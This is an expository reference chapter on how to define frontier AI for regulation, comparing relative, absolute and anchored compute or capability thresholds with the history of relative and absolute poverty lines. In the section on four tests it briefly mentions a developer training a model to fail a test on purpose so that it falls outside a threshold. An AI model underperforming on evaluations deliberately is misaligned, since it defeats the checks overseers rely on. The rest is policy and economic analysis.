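# Relative and absolute definitions of frontier AI

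## What a frontier definition is for, and three ways to draw its line

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of a given time. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the US think tank Third Way, listed seven of them in May 2026, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek. Governments and companies attach special duties to this group, such as testing for dangerous abilities, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model from theft. A frontier definition determines which models or developers belong to the group and so have these duties. No single definition is generally accepted. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists definitions based on a model's position relative to the best models, on capability combined with risk, and on the computing power used to train it, and adds that some people call the term hype.

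The main reason for having a frontier category is that oversight is expensive. In-depth evaluations and audits take specialists and time, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, warns that they may be too much for small organisations, academics and individuals. Regulators also have to read and check each report. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, calls regulation proportionate when the duties match the risk and the organisation has the resources to comply. Laws usually achieve this with thresholds. US labour law exempts businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue from some record-keeping, and US banking law puts banks with $250 billion or more in assets under closer supervision.

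A frontier line also works as a simple first filter, since a regulator cannot evaluate every model to find out which ones should be evaluated. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, therefore recommend a quantity that is easy to measure early on. Models above the line undergo more demanding tests, and the results help decide which safeguards they need.

### Unknown risks and known harms

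Lawmakers have two worries about advanced models, and a single definition often has to address both. One is that a model more capable than anything before it may have abilities that nobody has looked for. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, for example, scored close to zero on a test of arithmetic, and later versions suddenly did much better. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual progress. But for many tasks only a right answer counts, so a jump can still surprise people even if the underlying progress was smooth.

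The other worry is about harms that people can already describe, such as a model helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or a model breaking into computer networks. This worry applies to any model that can do these things, whether or not it is new.

Both ideas appear in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early proposal for safety standards whose contributors disagreed on which to prefer. The main text defines frontier models as highly capable foundation models (models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that could have capabilities dangerous enough to cause severe harm. This ties the rule to its purpose, public safety, but somebody has to judge how dangerous a model might be before anyone knows whether the rule applies to it. Some contributors preferred to cover any development aimed at new and broad capabilities, such as training a model with more computing power than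 those already in use. That avoids the difficult judgement but covers some models that turn out to be harmless.

The choice hardly matters while the newest models are the only dangerous ones, but it begins to matter as models age. Suppose a model released this year can guide a novice through making a pathogen, and in three years there are forty better models. Under a rule about unknown risks, the old model can leave the category because people have had three years to study it. Under a rule about known harms, it has to stay and the forty newer models have to join it, unless society has built better defences by then. Heim and Koessler recognise that the same ability may become less dangerous in this way, and that the line could then rise.

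### The four parts of a definition

Bommasani and colleagues describe a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a value. A full definition must also specify what the rule applies to and how the value changes over time. Writing one therefore involves four choices: the unit, the indicator, the cut-off and the rule for updating the cut-off.

A frontier definition can apply to a model, a system or a company. A model is the trained network, while a system includes the tools and software around it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defines the frontier in terms of models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, uses a similar definition but extends it to systems. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also covers agents, groups of agents and robots, and lets the boundary shift with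 the tools and permissions a model receives. Bommasani and colleagues caution against defining frontier companies by general measures such as headcount. A headcount rule would miss a small firm that built a very influential model, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did, but would include a large manufacturer that was only experimenting with AI.

The indicator is the quantity that the rule measures. It can describe the developer (staff, revenue), the resources used to make the model (computing power), the model itself (test scores) or its impact (number of users). A developer can estimate computing power before training starts, but has no final test scores until the model exists and no user numbers until after release. This timing limits what a law can require, because a developer that learns only after release that its model is over the line can no longer follow rules about how to train it.

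The cut-off is the value on the indicator where the duties begin, and the updating rule determines how that value changes. A law can set a number and let a regulator change it later, or it can include a formula that changes the number automatically. The European Union's AI Act sets the cut-off at 10^25 operations, which the European Commission may amend. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) criticises this cut-off as static while the computing power behind leading systems has doubled about every six months, a 350-million-fold rise over 13 years. Bommasani and colleagues want regulators to have the power to replace the indicator too, in case it stops measuring what it is meant to measure.

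### Training compute and test scores

Training compute, the indicator in most existing rules, is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. FLOP is a total, like the distance a car has driven, whereas a chip's speed is a rate, measured in FLOP per second. In Heim and Koessler's example, one Nvidia A100 chip running at its full speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. About a thousand such chips would have to run at full speed for a year to reach 10^25 FLOP.

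For large language models of the standard dense design there is a simple estimate, which the European Commission (2025) gives in its guidelines for developers:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is training compute, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Passing a token forward through the network takes roughly two, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass, which works out how to correct the parameters, takes about four. Researchers often write N for the number of parameters and call this the 6ND estimate. The Commission applies it to a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens and gets 6 × 3.8 × 10^9 × 3.3 × 10^12 ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The EU's line is about 130 times higher.

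A second method multiplies the number of chips by the running time, the chips' top speed and the share of that speed they reach. That share can be hard to determine. *Thomson* (2026), a developer's report on its own language models, gives an estimate of 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP for the larger one. The estimate uses usage rates measured while training the smaller model, and is about 2.2 times what an assumed usage rate of 30 per cent would have given. The Commission expects estimates to be accurate to within 30 per cent. The difference has no consequences for a model so far below 10^25 FLOP, but it could determine whether a model close to a threshold falls above or below it.

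Sources also disagree about which compute to count. The EU counts all the compute that builds up a model's capabilities before release, including later fine-tuning. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the first large run, arguing that fine-tuning usually adds about 1 per cent and that developers repeat it many times. Their argument was stronger in 2024 than it is now. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that reinforcement learning, a later kind of training, has grown in importance relative to pre-training, and so has the compute a model uses while answering, which no count of training compute includes.

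The main alternative to compute is a capability benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that makes different models' scores comparable. One well-known benchmark, MMLU, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Benchmark scores are more closely related than compute to what lawmakers worry about, but they are less reliable. Small changes in a question's wording can change the result, and the questions may have been in the model's training data. A low score is also weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, because better prompting may bring it out.

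### Absolute, relative and anchored lines

Let x be the indicator for one model, and M(t) the highest value that any model has reached by time t. The three families are then:

- **Absolute:** x ≥ z, where z is a fixed number.
- **Relative:** x ≥ k × M(t), where k is a fraction such as one tenth. Two variants use rank: a top-N definition covers the N highest models, and a percentile definition covers a set share of all models, such as the top tenth.
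- **Anchored:** x × E(t) ≥ z₀, where z₀ comes from the distribution in a chosen year 0 and E(t) is algorithmic efficiency, the capability that a unit of compute yields, compared with that year.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) studies what it calls frontier-connected thresholds. One of these is a relative compute line that includes every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far, so k = 0.1. Percentile definitions depend heavily on the reference population, which is the set of models being compared. The paper uses a database of about 450 notable models, so the top tenth contains about 45. Adding another 450 minor models would increase that to about 90, even if nothing changed at the frontier.

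Anchored lines are so far mainly proposals. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* discusses a line at 10^25 FLOP of "2023-level effective compute", meaning the amount of compute that now gives the performance 10^25 FLOP gave in 2023. *Frontier AI Regulation* describes a similar line, which falls by formula as benchmark results show efficiency improving, and compares it to how US law adjusts sums of money for inflation. The weak point is that there is no agreed way to calculate E(t), and the result depends on which performance test one picks.

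The three lines can start at the same point and later differ widely. The largest run of 2023 in Kumar and Manning's data, Google's Gemini Ultra, used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and a tenth of that is 5 × 10^24. This example assumes that the largest run then grows fourfold each year, the rate Heim and Koessler report, and that efficiency doubles every nine months, an estimate in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. Both rates are past averages, used here only as an illustration.

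| Line | At the start | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 5 × 10^24 FLOP | 5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Relative (a tenth of the largest run) | 5 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Anchored (same capability as at the start) | 5 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP |

The relative line has risen 64-fold and the anchored line has fallen 16-fold, so they now differ by a factor of about a thousand. A new model trained with 10^25 FLOP would be above the absolute and anchored lines but well below the relative one. A relative line tracks the newest models, where the unknown risks are, while an anchored line tracks a level of ability, and so known harms. An absolute compute line does neither for long, because it still covers models that are no longer new and misses later models that reach the same ability with less compute.

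How a line moves is a separate choice from what it measures. Kumar and Manning's line measures compute and moves, although discussions of frontier AI often use "compute threshold" to mean a fixed line and "capability" to mean a moving one. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses a relative capability line, which covers systems "no more than a year behind the state-of-the-art" on a broad set of benchmarks. A capability line can also be absolute, which makes it a capability bar. For example, it could cover any model able to take a non-expert through the design of a biological weapon. Anchoring adds little when the indicator is a test score, because a score already measures the capability that the compute produced. A hybrid line combines a fixed minimum with a moving part, as in x ≥ the larger of z and k × M(t).

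### Why poverty lines are a useful comparison

Statisticians who measure poverty have faced the same choice for much longer. Incomes, like the abilities of models, vary continuously, so a government that wants to count the poor or direct help to them has to draw a line. It can price a fixed basket of necessities (absolute), take a share of the current median income (relative), or take the relative line of some past year and adjust it only for prices (anchored). The economist Amartya Sen and the sociologist Peter Townsend argued in the 1980s over whether poverty is fundamentally absolute or relative. Decades of official figures show how each kind of line behaves when incomes rise or fall, while AI has no record of that length. The comparison has limits because poverty lines mark off the bottom of a distribution and frontier lines the top. One company's very large training run can move a maximum,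 whereas a median hardly moves when one household grows rich.

### Four tests

This reference applies four tests to each definition. The first is stability, which means that a developer planning a model can tell where the line will be on the day of release, and that the number of models covered stays within what a regulator can handle. A line can meet one of these conditions without meeting the other. For example, a top-five rule always covers five models, but no developer can be sure in advance that its model will be one of them.

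A definition resists gaming if a developer can't cross its line without changing the risk. A developer might game a definition by training a model to fail a test on purpose or by reporting compute in a favourable way. Rules that let developers decide whether they are covered are especially vulnerable to gaming.

A definition is comparable between countries if it classifies the same model the same way wherever the rule applies. A line set in FLOP does this if everyone counts FLOP the same way. With a relative line, the classification depends on whether the model is compared with others in its country or worldwide, because the best model in a small country may be far behind the world's leaders.

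The last test is what happens to a definition as capabilities diffuse, spreading from their first developers to many others through cheaper training, copying or open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *Frontier AI Regulation* noted in 2023 that others tended to reproduce released models within several years. It also suggested that if millions of people could build what only a handful of companies can build now, rules for developers might matter less, and more effort might have to go into regulating how people use the models and protecting against dangerous uses.

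## The argument between relative and absolute poverty lines

In 1899 the British social researcher Seebohm Rowntree collected detailed information about families in York and calculated how much money a family needed to stay physically fit. *Poverty in the United Kingdom* (Townsend, 1979) describes his method. Rowntree started with estimates of what adults and children need to eat, based partly on experiments with prisoners' diets in Scotland. He converted these into quantities of food and then into prices, and added minimum sums for clothing, fuel and household sundries. For a couple with three children, the total was 17 shillings and 8 pence a week, including 12 shillings and 9 pence for food. He counted a family as in poverty if its income after rent was below this total.

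The sociologist Peter Townsend thought this absolute line was much less scientific than it looked. The food requirement had some basis in nutrition research, but the other sums came from opinion or, for clothing, from what the thriftiest poor families spent, which may have been less than they needed. The budget was also very different from how people ordinarily lived. William Beveridge, who designed Britain's post-war social security, recommended a similar standard in which food took 58 per cent of the budget, but families of the same size with roughly the same income were spending 41 per cent on food.

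The basket did not stay fixed either. Rowntree's budget included a radio by 1936, as *Necessities Laid Bare* (Dunn, 2021) points out, and his increases to the line were about midway between the rise in prices and the rise in wages. ASPE, the policy research office of the US health department, reports that the minimum budgets American experts drew up over six decades also tended to rise in real terms as the population's real income rose.

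### Townsend's relative deprivation

Townsend concluded that absolute need does not exist. On his definition, people are in poverty when they lack the resources for the diets, activities and living conditions that are customary in their society. He accepted that a rich country may therefore have more poverty than a less rich one, and that poverty may rise while the economy grows.

He complained mainly that the government adjusted the official American line only for prices. Between 1959 and 1966 the average income of four-person families rose by 37 per cent and the line by 9 per cent. He also doubted that the price adjustment worked, and gave refrigerators as an example. Between 1958 and 1964 the cheapest model went up from $217 to $261 because manufacturers had added features such as self-defrosting. The consumer price index allowed for the better quality and recorded an 11 per cent fall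 in price, although a family with $217 could no longer buy a refrigerator.

Most relative lines today are a fixed share of average income. Townsend was the first to propose one, according to Dunn, but he regarded it as a rough substitute. His own method linked people's resources to things they went without, such as a refrigerator. In a later chapter, *Conceptualising Poverty*, Townsend objected when the European Commission settled on half of average income, and complained that measures of inequality were gradually replacing the concept of poverty. He wanted a criterion that could explain the line's position, such as the minimum acceptable way of life in a country.

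### Sen's objections and his resolution

Sen (1983), in *Poor, Relatively Speaking*, agreed that the relativists had done useful work, because politicians in post-war Britain had been close to declaring poverty eliminated by Rowntree's old standard. But Sen thought a purely relative view lost something essential. If the poor are defined as the bottom tenth, no policy can eliminate poverty. A line at 60 per cent of the median avoids this, since nobody has to fall below it, but it still ignores any gain that everybody shares.

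A relative poverty line also doesn't capture shared losses. Starvation was widespread in the Dutch "hunger winter" of 1944–45, but a measure that only compares people with each other could have missed it because nearly everyone was worse off. At the other extreme, Sen thought it absurd to call a man poor because he could buy only one Cadillac a day while his neighbours bought two.

Sen was equally critical of what he called the policy definition, which takes the level of state benefits as the poverty line, as researchers in Britain often did. Under this definition, raising benefits increases the number of people counted as poor, and cutting benefits reduces it. Benefit levels also depend partly on what a country can afford, and Sen objected that "inescapable poverty is still poverty".

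Sen's own position depends on two distinctions. An absolute line is different from a fixed one, because it can depend on things that vary over time. And having less than others is different from having too little *because* one has less than others. His example is an uncrowded beach. To enjoy it, you have to know about it when most people don't, so an absolute benefit depends on a relative advantage.

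To apply this to poverty, Sen separated four things that people tend to confuse. A bicycle is a commodity with a characteristic, transport. It gives its owner a capability, being able to get around, and perhaps also some pleasure. Sen argued that the standard of living consists of capabilities, not commodities or pleasure, because a disabled owner may be unable to ride the bicycle, and a cheerful person can be happy with very little.

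Poverty is then absolute in capabilities and often relative in commodities. The classic illustration comes from Adam Smith, who wrote in 1776 that the Greeks and Romans lived comfortably without linen, but that a day-labourer in most of Europe would now be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt. The capability is the same in both periods, but appearing in public without shame now requires a linen shirt because other people wear linen. Sen adds the modern example of a child in Britain who may need a television to follow lessons at school, while a child in Tanzania can get the same education without one.

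Sen's use of "capability" has little to do with the AI term. For Sen, a capability is something a person is free to do or be, and more of it is better. An AI model's capability is how well it performs a task, including tasks nobody should want it to do. Sen sets a minimum that everyone ought to reach, while a frontier line marks a level above which a model needs watching.

### The exchange of 1985

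Townsend responded to Sen with *A sociological approach to the measurement of poverty* (1985). Dunn quotes its central claim, that society is "manufacturing" needs while it decides who gets the resources to meet them. Townsend thought Sen had underestimated these needs because Sen started from individuals, as neo-classical economists do. Dunn takes the argument to imply that when all incomes rise together, needs rise just as much, and the poor are no better off. Sen (1985) replied in the same volume of the journal.

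Much of their disagreement comes down to a question of fact, namely how fast needs grow as a society gets richer. The view that they grow in full proportion is older than Townsend. Dunn traces it to Wilhelm Schulz, a German writer whom Marx quoted. In 1843 Schulz described a worker whose pay stays the same while national output per head rises by a third, and concluded that the worker has become poorer by a third. (It should be a quarter, since the worker's pay has gone from 1 to 3/4 of the average.)

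Dunn tested this view against surveys that follow the method of Mack and Lansley's *Poor Britain* (1985) and ask the public to vote on which items are necessities. Real median income in Britain rose by 77 per cent between 1983 and 2012. If needs had kept pace, many luxuries should have become necessities. But only one item voted a necessity in 2012, a telephone, had failed to get a majority in an earlier survey. On 14 occasions, an item that failed in 2012 had passed before. The votes do not record how good or expensive each item has to be, so they may miss some of the growth in needs. Even so, they are hard to reconcile with the view that needs rise in step with income.

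### Elasticity and the formulas

Economists describe the speed at which a line moves by its elasticity, the percentage by which it rises when the income standard rises by 1 per cent. For a line z and an income standard m, which may be the mean or the median, this is:

η = (dz/dm) × (m/z)

The elasticity of a poverty line with respect to average income, m, is 0 for an absolute line, z = zₐ, and 1 for a strongly relative line, z = k × m. Rich countries usually use strongly relative lines, with k typically between 0.4 and 0.6, and m is often the median.

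Ravallion and Chen, two World Bank economists, argue that a poverty line should rise less than proportionally with a country's average income. An IMF magazine article (2012) explains that a strongly relative line, which rises in full proportion, makes sense only if people care about nothing except their relative position, or if taking part in society costs almost nothing in the poorest places. Both assumptions are hard to believe. *Absolute and Relative Poverty Measurement* (Decerf, 2022) notes that in a very poor country a strongly relative line can be so low that some researchers doubt a person could survive on it.

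Hybrid lines aim for something in between. In 1998 the economist James Foster proposed a weighted geometric mean of a relative line zᵣ and an absolute line zₐ:

z = zᵣ^ρ × zₐ^(1−ρ), with ρ between 0 and 1

The weight ρ is also the elasticity, so anyone who uses this line has to state how relative it should be. Another hybrid, by the economists Anthony Atkinson and François Bourguignon, takes the higher of the two lines, z = max(zₐ, k × M), where M is mean consumption. Its elasticity jumps from 0 to 1 when k × M rises above zₐ.

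Ravallion and Chen (2011), in *Weakly Relative Poverty*, added a constant to that formula:

z = max(zₐ, a + k × M)

The constant a is the least it costs to take part in society, however poor the society is. Fitting the formula to the national poverty lines of developing countries gave zₐ = $1.25 a day, a = $0.60 and k = 1/3. The line stays at $1.25 a day until mean consumption, M, reaches $1.95 a day. Above that, its elasticity with respect to M is kM/(a + kM), which starts at about 0.5 and rises towards 1 without reaching it.

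The evidence favours an elasticity between the extremes. Across the developing countries in Ravallion and Chen's data, national lines rise with mean consumption at an average elasticity of about 0.66. Older studies they cite asked people how much money they needed to get by, and found elasticities of 0.51 for eight European countries and about 0.6 for the United States. But these figures mostly compare places or people at one time, and the line within a country can rise much more slowly. China left its official line unchanged in real terms for over twenty years while mean income quadrupled.

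A higher line in a richer country is also ambiguous. The same minimum may cost more there, or the country may have adopted a more generous minimum. Ravallion and Chen (2017) later dealt with this by treating a fixed line and a weakly relative line as lower and upper bounds.

### Doubling every income, and only the top ones

This example compares poverty lines in an invented society of eleven people. Their daily incomes are $1.50, $2.50, $3.20, $3.80, $5, $8, $11, $12, $13, $15 and $35, so the median is $8 and the mean is $10. The lines below all start at or near $4, and four people are poor under each. The Foster line uses ρ = 0.5 and half the median as its relative part.

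| Line | At the start | Every income doubles | Only the two highest double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | $4.00, 4 poor | $4.00, 1 poor | $4.00, 4 poor |
| Half the median | $4.00, 4 poor | $8.00, 4 poor | $4.00, 4 poor |
| 40 per cent of the mean | $4.00, 4 poor | $8.00, 4 poor | $5.82, 5 poor |
| Foster's hybrid | $4.00, 4 poor | $5.66, 2 poor | $4.00, 4 poor |
| Weakly relative | $3.93, 4 poor | $7.27, 3 poor | $5.45, 5 poor |

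When every income doubles, four people are still poor under either strongly relative line, although each of them can buy twice as much. Ravallion and Chen consider this unacceptable. Their weak relativity axiom requires measured poverty to fall whenever all incomes rise by the same proportion. Any line with an elasticity below 1 meets this requirement.

Doubling the two highest incomes leaves the median unchanged but raises the mean, so a fifth person falls below the lines based on the mean without losing any money. Townsend still preferred the mean, arguing that the median could hide how much a country could afford if a tiny group had very high incomes. The choice of average therefore matters as much here as the choice between a relative and a hybrid line.

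The same tests work on AI models. If four training runs use 100, 60, 15 and 6 units of 10^24 FLOP, an absolute line at 10 units and a relative line at a tenth of the largest run both cover the largest three models. If every run doubles, the absolute line covers all four and the relative line still covers three. If only the largest run doubles instead, the absolute line still covers three, but the relative line rises to 20 and the model at 15 drops out even though it hasn't changed.

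### From poverty to the frontier

For a rule about known harms, the ability to guide a novice through making a pathogen is the fixed bar, as appearing in public without shame was for Sen. Compute is the resource needed to reach it, like the linen. The compute needed at time t, R(t), falls as algorithms improve. Leaving a law's FLOP cut-off unchanged therefore treats compute as if it were the ability itself, just as Rowntree mistakenly treated a list of purchases as if it were the need itself.

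So far this argument supports a capability bar or an anchored line, but not a relative one. Linen became necessary because other people wore it, but a pathogen does not become harder to make because a rival company has trained a bigger model, so R(t) does not depend on the largest run. The compute requirement changes over time without being relative, which is the distinction Sen drew against Townsend.

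Some harms are closer to the linen shirt, because the capability needed to cause them depends on what others have. How capable a model must be to break into a computer network depends on how well the network is defended, and defenders can use AI too. Like Sen's visitor to the quiet beach, an attacker who knows of a software flaw benefits from others not knowing about it. For harms like these, the capability needed may rise as the best widely available models improve, which justifies a threshold that takes account of other models. The relevant comparison would be with the models defenders actually use, which need not be the largest.

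Sen also suggested measuring income in units adjusted for what each person can do with it, since an older or disabled person may need more money to get about. Effective compute, the quantity behind anchored lines, applies much the same idea to FLOP, but uses one average figure for the efficiency of everyone's algorithms. That average ignores the kind of individual differences that concerned Sen. A developer with unusually good methods could reach the bar while its effective compute, calculated with the industry's figure, was still below the line. Townsend's refrigerator illustrates a similar problem, since an efficiency index based on general benchmarks can improve at one rate while the compute needed for a particular dangerous task falls at another.

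Sen's charge that relative poverty is really inequality applies in a similar way to relative definitions of frontier AI. A relative line measures which models are ahead, not whether they are dangerous. A top-five rule would cover five models whether every model could help with a pathogen or all of them were harmless. This is a serious objection to using a relative line for known harms, and I see no good way around it when the difficulty of causing the harm does not depend on other models.

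For unknown risks the charge is much weaker, because a model's position at the frontier is evidence of how little anyone has studied it. This is also the kind of criterion Townsend asked for. A rule covering models within a year of the best could be based on how long outsiders need to understand a new model and prepare for it, and should change if they turned out to need two years. The threshold "a tenth of the largest run" has no such justification yet, so Townsend's complaint about half of average income applies to it too.

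An absolute line faces the opposite objection, that it preserves the assumptions of the year it was written. But an absolute line need not be fixed. A regulator can keep the harm constant and revise the number, if it has the power and the evidence to do so. It should avoid Sen's policy definition, which here would mean setting the cut-off so that the number of models suits the regulator's budget. That may be necessary, but it doesn't make the models the regulator can't afford to check any safer.

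### Where the comparison fails

A single error affects a relative line for frontier AI far more than a relative poverty line, because the AI line is drawn from the top of a much smaller population. Ravallion and Chen's latest surveys sampled 1.23 million households, so one wrong answer makes no visible difference to a median. Kumar and Manning's relative line depends on one training run, and if the estimate for that run is 30 per cent too high, so is the line. A top-five rule is less sensitive to this because its cut-off is the fifth-largest run, which stays the same if the largest run doubles in size.

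A relative frontier line based on the largest training run so far also cannot fall, because that maximum never goes down, whereas a median-income line can fall in a slump. It is possible for nobody to have less than 60 per cent of the median income, but the frontier category always has at least one member, because the largest run always meets a threshold set at a tenth of its own size.

Raising a poverty line means more people count as poor, while raising a frontier line means fewer models count as frontier. In a growing economy, a relative poverty line keeps some people eligible for help who would lose it under a fixed line. As AI advances, a relative frontier line releases older models from duties that a fixed line would keep in place. Someone who favours relative poverty lines out of concern for those at risk therefore has no reason, on that ground alone, to favour relative frontier lines.

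One of the two main arguments for relative poverty lines is that people suffer from having less than those around them. This argument has no counterpart for frontier AI, because a model endangers other people, and that danger does not increase when the model falls behind its rivals.

Poverty lines and frontier AI lines also create different incentives. A family has limited control over its income, and being counted as poor can qualify it for benefits. A developer chooses how much compute to use, often with the legal threshold in mind, and crossing that threshold brings duties. Mistakes also harm different people, since a poor family missed by a poverty line goes without help itself, while a dangerous model missed by a frontier line may harm people who had no part in building it.

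## How poverty lines behaved in booms, recessions and policy targets

Statisticians can count the poor in a single survey using several poverty lines. Because the people and their incomes stay the same, any difference between the counts comes from the lines. Such counts exist for Ireland, Britain and the United States, and they cover a boom, a recession and more than fifty years of growth.

### Ireland's boom

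Between 1994 and 2001 the median Irish income, adjusted for household size, rose from €139 to €274 a week, while prices rose by about 22 per cent. Layte, Nolan and Whelan (2015), in *Explaining Poverty Trends in Ireland During the Boom*, compared what different lines showed over those years. The share of people below 60 per cent of the median went up from 16 to 22 per cent. But under the 1994 line, raised only in step with prices, the share fell from about 16 per cent to about 2. (They put real income growth at over 75 per cent, which comes from subtracting inflation from the 97 per cent rise in money incomes. Dividing gives about 61 per cent.)

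Both results can be true of the same person. Suppose a single adult had €90 a week in 1994 and about €132 in 2001, enough to buy 20 per cent more. The relative line for a single adult rose from €83 to €164 in that time, so this person started above it and ended well below. The anchored line rose only to about €102, so the same person stayed above it.

Many people on benefits fell behind others even though their payments bought more. Unemployment Assistance rose by over 20 per cent in real terms and pensions by a good deal more, but income from work and property grew faster. About one old-age pensioner in twenty was below the relative poverty line in 1994, compared with one in two by 2001.

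Even the finding that relative poverty rose depends on which average the line uses. *Monitoring Poverty Trends in Ireland* (Whelan, Layte and colleagues, 2003), a longer report on the same surveys, found that the share below 60 per cent of the mean fell slightly, from 30.4 to 27.5 per cent.

The Irish government's target used "consistent poverty", which counts people only if they are below a relative line and lack at least one of eight basic items. With the line at 60 per cent of the median, this rate halved, from 8.3 to 4.1 per cent. The measure was also convenient for ministers when a member of parliament asked in 1999 whether the government would link welfare payments to average incomes. In a written answer, published in the Oireachtas' *Anti-Poverty Strategy* (1999), the minister conceded that poverty had risen somewhat under the relative lines but stressed the sharp fall in consistent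 poverty.

For some of the eight items, the share of people who lacked them had fallen close to the survey's margin of error by 2001. Whelan and colleagues recommended a new list because people had come to expect more.

Training compute grows far faster than Irish incomes did, and models count as frontier when they are above a line rather than below it. The number of models above a fixed compute line should therefore rise quickly, much as the number of people below Ireland's anchored poverty line fell. A fixed set of tests should become less useful once nearly every model passes, as the eight items did. The number of models above a relative line should depend on whether other developers keep up with the leader, so it could fall even while every model improves.

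### Britain's recession

Relative poverty in Britain fell in 2010–11 because median income fell. The median dropped from £432 to £419 a week, according to the BBC's *Child poverty down as household income drops*, and the poverty line, set at 60 per cent of the median, dropped from £259 to £251. A family with £255 a week in both years would have counted as poor in the first year but not the second. The share of children in poverty fell by two percentage points to 18 per cent, or 2.3 million.

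Incomes fell at every level, according to a summary of the official statistics, *Households below average income*. They fell by less among poorer households because benefits held up better than earnings. The Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS), a London research institute, noted that, unlike in earlier years, the fall in relative poverty did not reflect rising living standards among the poor. Absolute poverty rose for the population as a whole. British statisticians call an anchored line "absolute". In *Poverty* (Phillips 2012), a set of IFS slides, that line is 60 per cent of median income in 1996–97, held constant in real terms.

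The next year, incomes fell by similar proportions in all groups, so the two kinds of line gave different results. Public Finance's *Fewer children living in relative poverty* reports that the number of people in relative poverty stayed at 9.8 million. The number below the previous year's line rose from 9.8 to 10.8 million.

A relative poverty line can also move because of a policy aimed at other people, so that a household newly counts as poor though its circumstances haven't changed. *Child Poverty 2020* (2016), from the Centre for Social Justice, a British think tank critical of such lines, notes that a higher state pension raises the median income and so pushes more children below the line.

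If a shortage of chips or money made the largest training runs smaller, a frontier line set at a tenth of the past year's largest run would fall, as the British poverty line did. Models that had been just below the line would then acquire duties even though they had not changed.

### The American line and its rivals

In 1963–64, Mollie Orshansky, an economist at the US Social Security Administration, developed what became the official American poverty line. Fisher's *The Development and History of the Poverty Thresholds* explains that she began with the cost of the Agriculture Department's economy food plan, a diet for "temporary or emergency use when funds are low". She multiplied this cost by three because a 1955 survey had found that families of three or more spent about a third of their after-tax income on food. The result averaged $3,130 a year for a non-farm family of four.

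A different survey would have given a multiplier of just over four and a poverty line about a third higher. Orshansky called her measure "relatively absolute" because the multiplier came from the whole population's spending in a particular year.

In 1968 the Social Security Administration tried to raise the U.S. poverty line slightly to reflect higher living standards (Fisher, *The Development and History of the U.S. Poverty Thresholds*, 1997). The Bureau of the Budget prohibited the increase, and a government committee then decided to adjust the line only for prices. In 1973 another committee recommended recalculating the line every ten years, but the recommendation was not adopted. By 2025 the line for a family of four had reached about $32,970 (Congressional Research Service, *Poverty in the United States in 2025*, 2026), which is still Orshansky's standard at 2025 prices.

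Since 2011 the Census Bureau has also published the Supplemental Poverty Measure (SPM). Its line starts from a little over four-fifths of what the median family spends on food, clothing, housing, utilities, telephone and internet, then adds a fifth to that amount for other needs. The line therefore rises as families spend more on necessities. The official measure counts only cash income before tax, while the SPM adds tax credits and benefits such as food assistance, and subtracts taxes, work expenses and medical expenses.

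The SPM rate can change because families' resources change or because the line moves. To exclude the effect of a moving line, Wimer, Fox and colleagues (2016), in *Progress on Poverty*, carried the 2012 SPM line back to 1967, adjusting it only for prices. Poverty under this anchored line fell from 25.6 per cent in 1967 to 16.0 per cent in 2012, while the official rate rose from 14.2 to 15.0 per cent. When they anchored the line in 1967 instead, poverty fell from 19.1 to 11.6 per cent, so the anchor year changed the level much more than the trend.

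The contrast between the official line and the anchored SPM line comes mainly from what counts as income. It has little to do with relative and absolute poverty, since both lines follow prices alone. Without taxes and government transfers, the anchored rate would have risen from 26.9 to 28.7 per cent.

Wimer, Vinh and colleagues (2024), in *2023 Poverty Rates in Historical Perspective*, compared four lines using the SPM's definition of income throughout. Apart from a small difference in who counts as one household, only the line varies:

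| Line | Poor in 1967 | Poor in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Half the median (relative) | 15.1% | 17.8% |
| SPM, moving with spending on necessities | 18.5% | 12.9% |
| SPM line of 2012, anchored | 25.8% | 10.5% |
| SPM line of 2022, anchored | 27.9% | 12.0% |

The lines diverge even more for children. *2024 Child Poverty Rates in Historical Perspective* (Vinh, Wimer and colleagues, 2025) found that between 1967 and 2024 child poverty fell from 29.8 to 9.8 per cent under the line anchored in 2012, but rose from 15.8 to 20.0 per cent under the relative line.

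The choice of price index can matter too, even over a single year. The SPM rate rose from 12.4 to 12.9 per cent in 2023 although household incomes had increased. The SPM line follows the prices of necessities, which had risen faster than prices in general. Poverty fell under the line anchored in 2022, which follows general inflation. A line that officials recalculate from new data every year can also contain mistakes. In July 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics corrected errors in its benefit estimates for the SPM lines of 2019 to 2024. *Revising Supplemental Poverty Measure Estimates from 2019 to 2024* (2026) shows that the corrections changed the poverty rate by at most 0.3 percentage points.

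The poverty rate can change even when the poverty line is relative. *Poverty, not the poor* points to large changes in Israel, Luxembourg, Sweden and the United Kingdom, although the American relative rate stayed near 17 per cent from 1980 to 2020.

By analogy, a decision to count reinforcement learning as training compute could change the trend in frontier models as much as moving the threshold would. If a law lets a regulator revise the threshold, the regulator may still keep it unchanged for decades, as American officials have done with Orshansky's poverty standard. The political pressure would be different, though, because raising a frontier threshold frees developers from duties.

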